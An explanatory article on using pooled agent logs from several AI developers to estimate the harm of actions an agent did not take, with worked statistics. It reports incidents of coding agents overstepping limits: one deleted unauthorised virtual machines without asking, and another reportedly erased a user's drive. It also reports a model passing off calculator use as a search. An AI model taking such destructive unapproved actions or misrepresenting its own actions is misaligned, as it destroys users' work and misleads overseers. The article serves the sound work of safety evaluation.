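# Pooling incident and outcome data across AI developers to assess actions a system did not take

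## What is being pooled, and what is an assessment of an action not taken?

Companies that run AI agents keep logs of what the agents did and what happened afterwards. These logs contain results only for the actions an agent took. A counterfactual assessment estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it requires evidence that a developer's own logs don't contain. Pooling, which means analysing several developers' records together, is one proposal for finding that evidence.

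A coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Suppose a user tells one to clean up a project. The agent can delete a directory immediately or ask first. If it deletes a directory that held files the user wanted, the harm is the loss of those files. Suppose also that this agent nearly always asks. Its developer wants to know how often users would lose files if it deleted without asking, perhaps because users complain about the questions or because the next version will ask less. The agent has almost never deleted without asking, so there are almost no results to examine.

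Real cases come close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can mask commands that wipe data. Five months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described an incident inside the company. A user had authorised the deletion of remote virtual machines numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6.

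### What a log entry holds

A usable entry has five parts: the situation the system faced, the action it took, the probability that it would choose that action, the outcome, and how long anyone watched for an outcome. For the cleanup request, an entry might record a directory with no backup, the action "ask", a probability of 0.999, no files lost, and seven days of follow-up.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. The rule is usually probabilistic, so the same request can lead the system to ask a question one time and delete the next. The logging policy is the one that produced the records (here, "nearly always ask"), and the target policy is the one whose results the developer wants to estimate ("delete without asking").

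This vocabulary comes from work on advertising and recommendation systems, which faced the same gap much earlier. In *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017), a system receives an input x, responds with an action y and gets feedback δ(x, y) only for the y it chose, such as a click on an advertisement or the time a reader spends on a news page. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees the payout of only the arm he pulled. Similarly, in *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016), every available action a has a result R(a) that would follow if the system took it, but the dataset contains only R(A), where A is the action the system took. Each cleanup request therefore has two possible results, one for deleting and one for asking, and the log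 records only one of them.

The propensity of a recorded action is the probability that the system would take it. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) describes software for running experiments of this kind, in which the propensity is an optional field, and explains that analysts who have it can use old logs to evaluate policies that never ran. Roughly, if an agent deletes a directory unasked on one occasion in a thousand, the analyst has to count each such occasion as a thousand, which is impossible without knowing the propensity. An advertising system can easily save this number, but it is harder to get for a language-model agent, which can delete a directory with many different commands. The propensity of "delete" is the total probability of all of them, and a developer might have to estimate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting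 how often it deletes the directory.

The situation is also harder to record than it sounds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The paper is about benchmark tests, but the division suits deployed agents equally well. The inputs include the task, the available tools and any standing instructions. Some of these are held by the model's provider and others in the software around the model, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take considerable work. The execution may run to thousands of steps. A record that keeps only success or failure omits all this. As the paper points out, such a record would score an agent that failed through a small syntax error the same as one that failed by deleting an entire branch of a code repository.

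Outcomes are probably the weakest part. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through. It also could not reliably link separate requests from outside customers' software into one session. Some harms also surface late. If a log closes when the session ends, a user who discovers the missing directory a week later is recorded as having lost nothing. The entry needs its fifth part because "no harm in ten minutes" and "no harm in a month" are different results.

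### Full logs, counts and reports

Developers could share much less than complete entries, and mostly the choice is between four kinds of record.

Full logs contain all five parts for every occasion, including uneventful ones, while summary counts give only totals. Anthropic, for example, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and judged that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. That figure is useful as a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which an incident could have occurred, which is the denominator of any incident rate. OpenAI also gives a summary figure when it forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. But people outside the company cannot regroup the cases behind a total. If a developer publishes only the number of directories its agent deleted and the number of complaints,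 an outsider cannot separate the directories that had backups from those that did not.

An incident report describes one event that went wrong. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that they had told the agent to delete unnecessary files in a project directory and that it began deleting the whole C: drive instead. They noticed only when error messages appeared, and put the loss at 700 gigabytes. The account is unverified. It describes the action, the harm and some of the situation, but not the commands the agent ran, how likely it was to run them, or how many other people typed much the same instruction and lost nothing. If accurate, the report shows that this failure is possible, but it can't be used to calculate how often the failure happens.

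Near-miss reports cover events that could have become incidents but did not. For example, an agent deletes a directory the user wanted, but a backup restores every file. These reports are attractive because near misses can greatly outnumber harmful incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. It also cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. Whether AI agents show a similar ratio is unknown, and the paper makes its case for near-miss reporting conditional on it.

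Definitions matter more than usual when records from different companies are pooled, because two developers with identical events could report quite different totals. Here, an incident is an event in which a system's action caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. The deletion of machines 5, 6 and 7 qualifies whether or not anyone lost work, because the user had authorised deleting three other machines. Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents, and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

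### Three questions that share a name

People use "counterfactual" for at least three questions about the cleanup agent, and records that are enough to answer one of them may be useless for another.

**What would happen on average if the agent deleted without asking?** This is the developer's question, and it is about a rate over many occasions. To answer it, the developer needs to compare the outcomes of deleting without asking with the outcomes of asking, in situations like the ones it cares about. It also needs to know something about why the agent chose as it did. If the agent deletes without asking mainly when a directory looks like disposable build output, the loss rate among those few deletions will be low, but the rate could be far higher if it deleted every directory without asking.

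*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this error in a small experiment with two trained agents in a T-shaped maze. The maze had a reward at one end, and the type of floor always matched the reward's side. When the reward was on the left, each agent went left 99.6% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor. With the reward on the left, one agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the other did so only 53.6% of the time because it had been following the floor. The experiment concerns what causes an agent's choices and the cleanup question concerns their effects, but the error is the same. Analysts who have only logs must assume that the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual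 Inference from Biased Data Sets* states this assumption formally as unconfoundedness. The assumption is hard to defend when the logs omit what the agent saw.

An investigator or a court might want to know whether a particular user would have kept their files if the agent had asked before deleting them, but an average can't settle that. In an invented example, users lose wanted files on 5 of every 100 occasions when the agent deletes at once, and on 1 of every 100 when it asks first, since some people approve without reading. At most 1 of the 5 losses under immediate deletion would also have happened if the agent had asked, so asking would have prevented at least 4 of them, or 80%. But we can't tell from these figures which losses asking would have prevented.

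Going further requires a detailed record of the one event and a way to run it again. Déletang and colleagues could do this because their agents ran in a simulator, where an analyst can return to an earlier state, keep the same random seed, change a single action and see what follows. With a deployed agent, the user is part of the environment, and an analyst can't return the user to an earlier state. Users also differ in how they work, and an approval prompt would have changed nothing for someone who lets the agent act without manual approval. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, worked this way in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

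**What would a different system have done with the same request?** Answering this requires recorded situations and access to the other system, but no outcome data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations from an earlier deployment, keep the opening unchanged and have another model write the next response. OpenAI uses the method to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in tests with GPT-5 models the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time.

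Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their commands change files, and the next step depends on those changes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge model tried to pick the genuine session out of each pair, it picked the replayed one 42% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). The replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than its predecessor did, although the absolute rates stayed low. The replays do not measure how many people would have lost something they needed, which is part of the average question.

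### Another developer's records, or more of one's own

In an example that again uses invented numbers, the cleanup agent handled 10,000 requests. It asked first in 9,990 of them and deleted without asking in the other 10, with no losses. Ten deletions without a loss are weak evidence that deleting unasked is safe, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a true loss rate as high as 26%.

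The developer can wait for more of its own records, which arrive at ten unasked deletions per 10,000 requests, or it can run experiments to collect them sooner. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) shows how to collect a limited amount of extra log data so that the estimate improves as much as possible. An experiment with film recommendations may lead users to watch a few dull films, but an experiment with deletions would lose users' files unless the developer ran it on copies. With copies, the developer would have to guess which files users would have missed.

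The developer can also use another company's records. A company whose agent behaves the same way adds volume, providing ten more unasked deletions for every 10,000 requests without the wait. A company whose agent deletes unasked half the time adds variety of actions, and its 10,000 requests provide 5,000 outcomes of the kind the first developer lacks. The question is whether another company's records improve the assessment more than additional records of the developer's own. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on the pooled logs of frontier AI systems, so most of the evidence has to come from statistical theory and other industries.

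Pooling can make data less relevant, because the same deletion command does different things in different products. By default, OpenAI's Codex agents run in a sandbox that restricts file edits to the current project, but users can approve commands that run outside it with full access. A mistake that deletes a folder for one user could therefore erase a whole drive for another. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 replays of staff traffic as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of how the model will behave for customers. Applying results from a rival's customers calls for at least as much caution. A developer's own records can also become less relevant as its users change. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspected that the new users had shifted its measurements.

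Suppose nearly all of the second company's users keep backups and lose files in 0.1% of deletions they didn't ask for, while most of the first company's users don't keep backups and would lose files in 5% of such deletions. An estimate for the first company based on the 5,000 borrowed outcomes would then be close to 0.1%, with a narrow margin of error. Borrowing another 50,000 outcomes from the second company would narrow the margin further but would not bring the estimate closer to 5%.

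## What can one developer's own logs say about actions its system did not take?

A developer can try to learn more from its own records before borrowing another company's. Suppose Developer A's cleanup agent has handled 10,000 requests and deleted without asking in about 100 of them (1%). The developer wants to know how often users would lose files if the agent always deleted without asking. Assume the true loss rate is 2%, though Developer A doesn't know this.

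### Counting rare actions more heavily

The standard method is importance weighting, which counts each logged outcome in proportion to how much likelier the target policy was to take the recorded action than the logging policy. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, give the basic version, called inverse propensity scoring, as an average over the log:

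estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of entries, xᵢ is the situation in entry i, aᵢ is the action and rᵢ is the outcome (1 if the user lost a wanted file, 0 if not). μ is the logging policy and π is the target policy. The ratio in square brackets is the weight.

Each deletion made without asking has a weight of 100, because a policy of always deleting without asking would do so with probability 1 and Developer A's agent did so with probability 0.01. Requests where the agent asked first have a weight of 0, because the always-delete policy would never ask. If 2 of the 100 deletions lost files, the weighted sum is 200, and dividing by the 10,000 requests gives an estimated loss rate of 2%.

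This weighting gives the right answer on average. For a single request, the agent deletes unasked with probability 0.01, and in that case the outcome is multiplied by 100 in the sum. Since 0.01 × 100 = 1, the request contributes, on average, the loss rate that deletion would have. In general, each possible action a contributes μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × v(x, a), where v(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in situation x. The μ terms cancel, leaving π(a | x) × v(x, a). Summing over all actions gives the average outcome of the target policy, so the estimator is unbiased.

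In this example, dividing 2 losses by 100 deletions gives the same answer with less work. The weights are needed when the agent's choice depends on the situation. Suppose a larger log has a million requests, half for folders of disposable build output and half for other folders, and the agent is far more likely to delete without being asked in the first kind.

| | Build output | Other folders |
|---|---|---|
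| Requests | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of deleting unasked | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Unasked deletions | 9,500 | 500 |
| Losses | 38 | 18 |
| Weight of each loss | 52.6 | 1,000 |
| Weighted losses | 2,000 | 18,000 |

The raw loss rate is 56 in 10,000, or 0.56%. The weighted rate is 20,000 in a million, or 2%, which is the rate users would experience if the agent deleted without asking in every case. The raw rate is too low because the agent mostly deleted where deletion was safe.

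The cancellation fails if μ is zero. The method therefore requires support, meaning that in every situation the logging policy had some chance of taking each action the target policy would take. If Developer A's agent never deletes unasked, every weight is 0 and so is the sum. The log is then compatible with any loss rate, but an analyst could misread the sum as a rate of 0%.

Partial gaps cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent never deletes anything in photo folders without being asked, and photo folders make up 10% of requests, the sum counts all of those requests as harmless, so the estimate could be up to 10 percentage points too low. Agarwal and Kakade point out that, in general, no method can avoid an error of about the size of the gap. More logs from the same agent would not help, because they would have the same gap.

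Even with full support, the estimate can be imprecise. The same notes give its variance as:

variance = (1/n) × (average of σ²w² + variance of vw)

In this formula, w is the weight, v is the average outcome as before, and σ² is the variance of the outcome for a given action in a given situation. For Developer A's 10,000 requests, σ² for a deletion is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The squared weight is 10,000 in 1% of entries and 0 in the rest, so the first term is 1.96. The second term is 0.04. Dividing their sum by 10,000 gives 0.0002, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. An exact 95% interval for 2 losses in 100 deletions runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

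Developer A would need 500,000 requests to reduce the standard error to 0.2 points. At current rates, about 100 users would lose files during those requests.

Analysts sometimes cap the weights to make estimates less variable. If Developer A capped its weights at 20, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate would average 0.4% instead of 2%. When the outcome is a harm, capping therefore makes a rarely taken action look safer than it is.

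All of these estimates also assume that requests and their consequences stay the same after the log ends.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

An analyst can instead use the direct method, which starts by fitting a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. The analyst then averages the model's predictions for "delete" over all 10,000 requests to estimate the target policy's average outcome. These estimates vary less from one log to the next because the method doesn't divide by small probabilities.

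The direct method can produce an estimate even when the agent has never deleted a folder without asking. For example, the model could learn from cases where the agent deleted a folder after the user approved. But those users had a chance to refuse, and users with something to lose were probably the ones who did. A loss rate learned from approved deletions would therefore be too low for unasked ones, and nothing in the log would show the error. Saito, Aihara and colleagues warn in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* that analysts can't easily tell from the data how badly such a model is wrong. A larger log doesn't necessarily help, since a model of the wrong form can stay wrong however much data it gets.

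Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods by using the weighted outcomes to correct the model's predictions. Suppose Developer A's model predicts a 1% chance of loss for every deletion. Over the 100 recorded deletions, it predicts 1 loss, but 2 occurred. Multiplying this shortfall of 1 by the weight of 100 and dividing by the 10,000 requests gives a correction of 1 percentage point, which raises the estimate from 1% to 2%.

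The estimator needs only the propensities or the model to be right. Correct propensities let the correction remove the model's error on average, while a correct model's errors average out to zero, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. This suits developers of language-model agents because they usually have to estimate their propensities. The estimator still needs support, because if the log contains no unasked deletions, there is no data to correct the model with and the estimate is just the model's prediction.

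The gain in precision is also small for rare harms. If Developer A's model correctly predicted 2% for every deletion, the standard error would fall only from 1.41 to 1.40 percentage points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which deletions will cause a loss. If the log recorded whether each folder had a backup, the model might predict some of these losses, and the standard error would then fall further. Saito and colleagues note that a doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than weighting alone when the model is poor.

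A dataset from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN shows how a company can test methods for estimating the results of actions its system did not take. For seven days in November 2019, ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each display of recommendations to one of two policies, one that chose items at random and one that adapted to past clicks. An analyst can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the actual rate. In the campaign covering all items, the random policy had a click rate of 0.35% over 1.4 million displays, and the adaptive policy had 0.50% over 12.2 million. Even with only 80 items to choose from, the researchers had to simulate the policies repeatedly to calculate the propensities, which are the probabilities that a policy would show each item.

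A developer of coding agents could run the same check by randomly assigning requests to two versions of its agent. It would need a great many requests, because lost files are presumably much rarer than cases where the agent asks first or deletes.

### Long tasks and free text

So far each request has involved a single decision, but agents usually take many steps. To assess a different way of doing a whole task, the analyst has to multiply together the weights of all the steps. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight for the task is 2 to the power of 20, or about a million.

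If the logging agent chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always chose the first, only about one logged task in a million would follow the target policy all the way through. A log of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of containing even one such task, and without one the estimate would be zero.

Small differences also compound. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 300 steps multiplies to a weight of about 2.3 million, and Williams and colleagues report that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

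Developer A can avoid most of this by asking only what would happen if the decision to delete or ask changed and the current agent still took every other step. Each task then has only one weight. However, the answer won't cover a new agent that also behaves differently before or after that decision, for example by making a backup first.

Free text causes a similar problem within a single step. If an agent writes a 200-token message (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token has a 90% chance of being chosen, the probability of that exact message is about 7 in 10 billion. Almost no message would appear twice in the log, and another model would almost never write the same one.

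Analysts have to group actions into categories such as "delete without asking" and "ask first". This assumes either that actions in a category have similar consequences, or that the new agent would take them in the same proportions as the logged system. Suppose 90 of Developer A's 100 deletions made without asking moved files to a recycle bin, with a loss rate of 0.2%, while the other 10 erased files permanently, with a loss rate of 5%. The category's overall loss rate is about 0.7%, far too low for a new agent that always erases permanently. Splitting the category would fix this but leave only 10 relevant outcomes.

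Sorting mistakes also affect the estimate. With a weight of 100 and 10,000 requests, each loss the analyst overlooks lowers the estimate by one percentage point. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching logs for coding agents that deleted a database. They advise designing the search to miss as few real cases as possible, because such events are rare enough for people to check false alarms by hand.

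### Replaying old requests with a new model

Importance weighting requires the probability that the new agent would take each recorded action. A developer can estimate this by replay, restarting the new model many times from each recorded situation. Replaying the old model can recover a missing propensity in the same way, but replay does not add outcomes to the log.

Since December 2025, OpenAI has published research on evaluations built from real conversations. The replay study by Williams and colleagues covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the actual rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

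The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got only 7 right. The method's forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

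For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. It also underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay setup and the live product. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

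The researchers also replayed about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff. They simulated the tools because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The simulator, another language model, had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only connections to network services. When the simulator had these resources, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them.

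Even a simulation this realistic can't show whether a user needed the deleted files. Engineers who reconstruct road crashes can use the physics of braking and impact, but nothing equivalent exists for working out which files a user wanted to keep.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI's Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also tested replay on data from outside the company's own recent traffic, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, close enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat is old and consists mostly of short chats, so the test is weak evidence of how well a rival's recent agent logs would work.

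### Dropping an action after early bad luck

Developers change their agents in response to what they see, which affects what their later logs contain. Suppose a developer lets its agent delete files without asking, but disables this if any user loses files in the first 50 uses. If the true loss rate is 1%, the chance of 50 uses without a loss is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that the developer will disable the action.

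Every developer that stops its agent from deleting without asking has seen at least one loss in at most 50 uses, so its observed loss rate is at least 2%, which is at least double the true rate. Because the agent no longer deletes without asking, the developer's log will never contain the evidence to correct that estimate. A developer that saw no losses also has a wrong estimate, 0%, but its agent keeps deleting without asking, so later outcomes will correct it.

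Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that people and organisations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. They called this the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a stove, even a cold one.

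Using an action less often is enough to cause the bias. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which a learner twice tries an option whose results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. An unlucky start therefore affects the final average more than a lucky one, because fewer later results dilute it. Across learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59% of them are below zero.

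Careful statistics don't fully remove the problem. Denrell shows that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which takes the number of observations into account, have correct beliefs on average. Most of them still end up below that average, because a minority with high estimates raises it. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) also found that people can form biased judgments even when they process their information perfectly and know how they got it.

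A developer could disable the action after two losses in the first 50 uses instead of after one. It would then drop an action with a 1% loss rate 9% of the time instead of 40%, but it would also keep an action with a 5% loss rate 28% of the time instead of 8%. Denrell and March make the general point that protection against rejecting good options makes people more likely to persist with bad ones.

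Other people can sometimes cause a system to resume an action it had dropped. Denrell and Le Mens (2007), in *Interdependent Sampling and Social Influence*, proposed that other people's attitudes can influence us by changing what we are exposed to. A developer's logs could gain new outcomes in this way if customers switched off the agent's questions and it then made deletions without asking. Such exposure doesn't reliably correct mistaken evaluations. Le Mens and colleagues (2019) found that it can make evaluations either more positive or more negative, depending on how it interacts with what people already believed.

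Other developers' logs are a more promising source. If five developers face the same 1% loss rate and each applies the strict rule to its own results, the chance that all five drop the action is 0.395^5, or about 1%, so at least one will almost certainly keep collecting outcomes.

This works only if the developers decide independently. If all five disabled the action as soon as any one of them had a loss in its first 50 uses, they would keep it only if all 250 uses passed without a loss. The chance that all five drop it would be about 92%. Denrell and Le Mens (2016) modelled a milder version, in which people are more likely to try popular options. If most of the group dislikes an option early on, everyone is unlikely to try it again, so their opinions of it stay the same.

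## How are logs from several systems combined, and what does that gain?

A second company, Developer B, has a cleanup agent that has also handled 10,000 requests, but it deletes files without asking in 20% of them. Its log contains about 2,000 deletions made without asking, compared with about 100 in Developer A's. We assume for now that an action has the same effect whichever system takes it, so 2% of these deletions lose wanted files at both companies. We also assume that both companies get the same mix of requests. The proofs below need both assumptions, but real developers may not meet either one.

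### Three ways to combine logs

Aman Agarwal, Soumya Basu, Tobias Schnabel and Thorsten Joachims compared three estimators in *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*. They had in mind a single company that often updates its system and has a log from each old version, but the same mathematics applies to logs from different companies.

The naive estimator gives each entry the weight it would have in its own log, then averages over all the entries. Developer A's deletions have a weight of 100 and Developer B's have a weight of 5. If files were lost in 2 of A's deletions and 40 of B's, the weighted sum is 2 × 100 + 40 × 5 = 400, and dividing by 20,000 requests gives 2%. The calculation is correct, but A's 2 losses contribute as much to the sum as B's 40. If A's log had happened to contain 4 losses, the estimate would have been 3%.

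The balanced estimator divides by the average propensity across the pool:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ̄(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

The symbols mean the same as for a single log, except that μ̄ is the average of the developers' logging policies, counting each developer in proportion to its number of requests. For an unasked deletion this average is 10.5%, so every such deletion has a weight of about 9.52, regardless of the developer. The 42 losses again give an estimate of 2%, but two extra losses at Developer A would raise it only to 2.1%.

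The weighted estimator makes a separate estimate from each log and then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. In this example, A's estimate gets about 5% of the weight and B's about 95%.

The naive and weighted estimators need support in every log, while the balanced estimator needs it only in the pool as a whole. If Developer A's agent never deleted unasked, the naive estimate would average 1%, half the true rate, because A's 10,000 requests would all count as harmless. The balanced estimator would use an average propensity of 10% and still give 2%. It also works when logs have opposite gaps. If one agent deletes unasked only in photo folders and another only outside them, an evaluator can estimate what would happen if an agent deleted every folder unasked only by combining the two logs.

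### When more data makes the estimate worse

Developer A's log alone gives a standard error of 1.41 percentage points, as calculated earlier. The number of losses averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, which the analyst divides by 100 expected deletions. For Developer B, the number of losses averages 40 with a standard deviation of 6.31, and dividing that by 2,000 expected deletions gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points.

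When the logs are the same size, the naive estimate is the plain average of the two separate estimates, so its standard error is √(1.41² + 0.32²) / 2 = 0.72 points. The balanced estimator adds up the losses before dividing. Their total has a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of √(1.41² + 6.31²) = 6.47. Dividing that standard deviation by 2,100 gives a standard error of 0.31 points.

| Records | Standard error (percentage points) |
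|---|---|
| A alone | 1.41 |
| A plus 10,000 requests from an identical agent | 1.00 |
| A and B, naive | 0.72 |
| B alone | 0.32 |
| A and B, balanced | 0.31 |

Adding A's log to B's in the naive way would more than double the standard error compared with using B's log alone, because the few heavily weighted entries from A add more noise than information. By the variance formula, discarding the noisier of two logs improves the naive estimator whenever that log's variance per entry is more than r + 2 times the other's, where r is the noisier log's size divided by the other's. Here r is 1, so the threshold is 3, and A's variance per entry is about 20 times B's.

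Agarwal, Basu and colleagues give a small example where the damage is greater. It has two kinds of input and two possible responses, one worth 10 and the other worth 1. The target policy picks the better response 80% of the time, while one logging policy picks it 90% of the time and the other only 20%. With one entry from each log, the naive estimator has a variance of 64.27, and dropping the entry from the dissimilar policy reduces this to 4.27. The balanced estimator has a variance of 12.43 with both entries, so it too would do better without that entry. The weighted estimator gets slightly below 4.27 by giving the dissimilar log only about 2% of the weight. For rare harms, this problem affects the balanced estimator much less, and in the cleanup example it gains a little from A's log.

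The researchers also ran tests on three public datasets for labeling items. The target policy was a classifier trained on 35% of the training data. One logging policy was trained on 30% and the other on between 2% and 20%. The weaker policy's log ranged from a tenth to nine times the size of the better policy's. Discarding the weaker policy's log could reduce the naive estimator's variance substantially, mainly when the two logging policies were very different and the weaker one's log was small. The balanced and weighted estimators never had a higher variance than the naive one, and the researchers proved that this holds in general. The weighted estimator did better than the balanced one when the logging policies differed a lot, and worse when they were similar.

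For two logs of equal size, the weighted estimator's variance is 4v / (1 + v)² times the naive estimator's, where v is the ratio of the logs' variances per entry. If the two systems' policies are identical, v = 1 and weighting gains nothing. In the cleanup example, v is about 20, and weighting removes 82% of the variance.

But an analyst has to estimate those variances from the logs, which is risky when harm is rare. Developer A's log has about a 13% chance of containing no losses from unasked deletions. The estimated variance for A would then be zero, and the weighted estimator would give all the weight to A's estimate of 0%, despite 40 losses at Developer B. In the researchers' tests, a few hundred entries were enough to estimate the weights well, but the outcome was the number of correct labels, and correct labels are not rare. For rare harms, the balanced estimator looks like the safer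 choice.

### The most precise estimate a pool allows

Since neither the balanced nor the weighted estimator always wins, a developer might wonder whether something better than both exists. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, answered this by deriving an efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach as the logs grow. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, write it in a form that is easy to interpret:

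variance = V/n + average over x of Σₐ π(a | x)² σ²(x, a) / [Σₖ nₖ μₖ(a | x)]

V measures how much the target policy's average outcome varies between situations. It is zero in the cleanup example because every folder carries the same 2% risk. The sum over k in the square brackets is the expected number of times the pool would take action a if every request were of type x. For unasked deletions, this is 10,000 × 0.01 + 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,100. With σ² = 0.0196, the lowest possible standard error is √(0.0196 / 2,100), or 0.306 percentage points, slightly below the balanced estimator's 0.308.

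The gap can be much wider when outcomes depend on the situation. Kallus and colleagues showed that a doubly robust estimator reaches the bound if it uses the average propensity and its outcome model becomes accurate as the logs grow. The analyst trains the model on one part of the pool, applies it to another and then swaps the two parts, so that the model never predicts outcomes it was trained on.

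The bound stays the same whether or not the analyst knows which log each entry came from. In principle, a pool could leave out company names once it had the average propensities. In practice, the names still help because no outcome model is perfect. When Kallus and colleagues fitted the model to reduce the final estimate's variance, treating the logs as separate samples reduced the error by up to 45% compared with ignoring the separation.

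The test used collections of handwritten digits. The target policy was a classifier, and the task was to estimate how often it would name the right digit. One logging policy followed the classifier 95% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, while the other followed it 5% of the time. None of the older estimators consistently performed best.

*Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) presents an estimator that improves on all three older ones without an outcome model. It corrects for chance variation in which actions appear in the logs. The propensities imply 2,100 unasked deletions, but the pool might contain 2,200, with 44 losses. The balanced estimator would still divide the 44 losses by 2,100 and give 2.1%. Correcting for the extra 100 deletions brings the estimate back to 2%.

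They repeated the digit test 200 times with known propensities. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the estimated accuracy on one of the collections. The ratio is the number of records from the policy that resembles the target to the number from the mostly random policy.

| Estimator | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.66 | 2.64 | 1.16 |
| Balanced | 2.50 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
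| Weighted | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Doubly robust (Kallus and colleagues) | 2.04 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Corrected for luck (Huh and Seo) | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The doubly robust estimator does badly in the left-hand column, even though it is in theory the better choice for large logs. The theory assumes an accurate outcome model, and these logs had fewer than 4,000 entries, most of them from a policy that was usually guessing. The logs also record single decisions with an immediate right or wrong answer, so the results are weak evidence of how the estimators would perform on an agent's long tasks.

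### Different behaviour against more records

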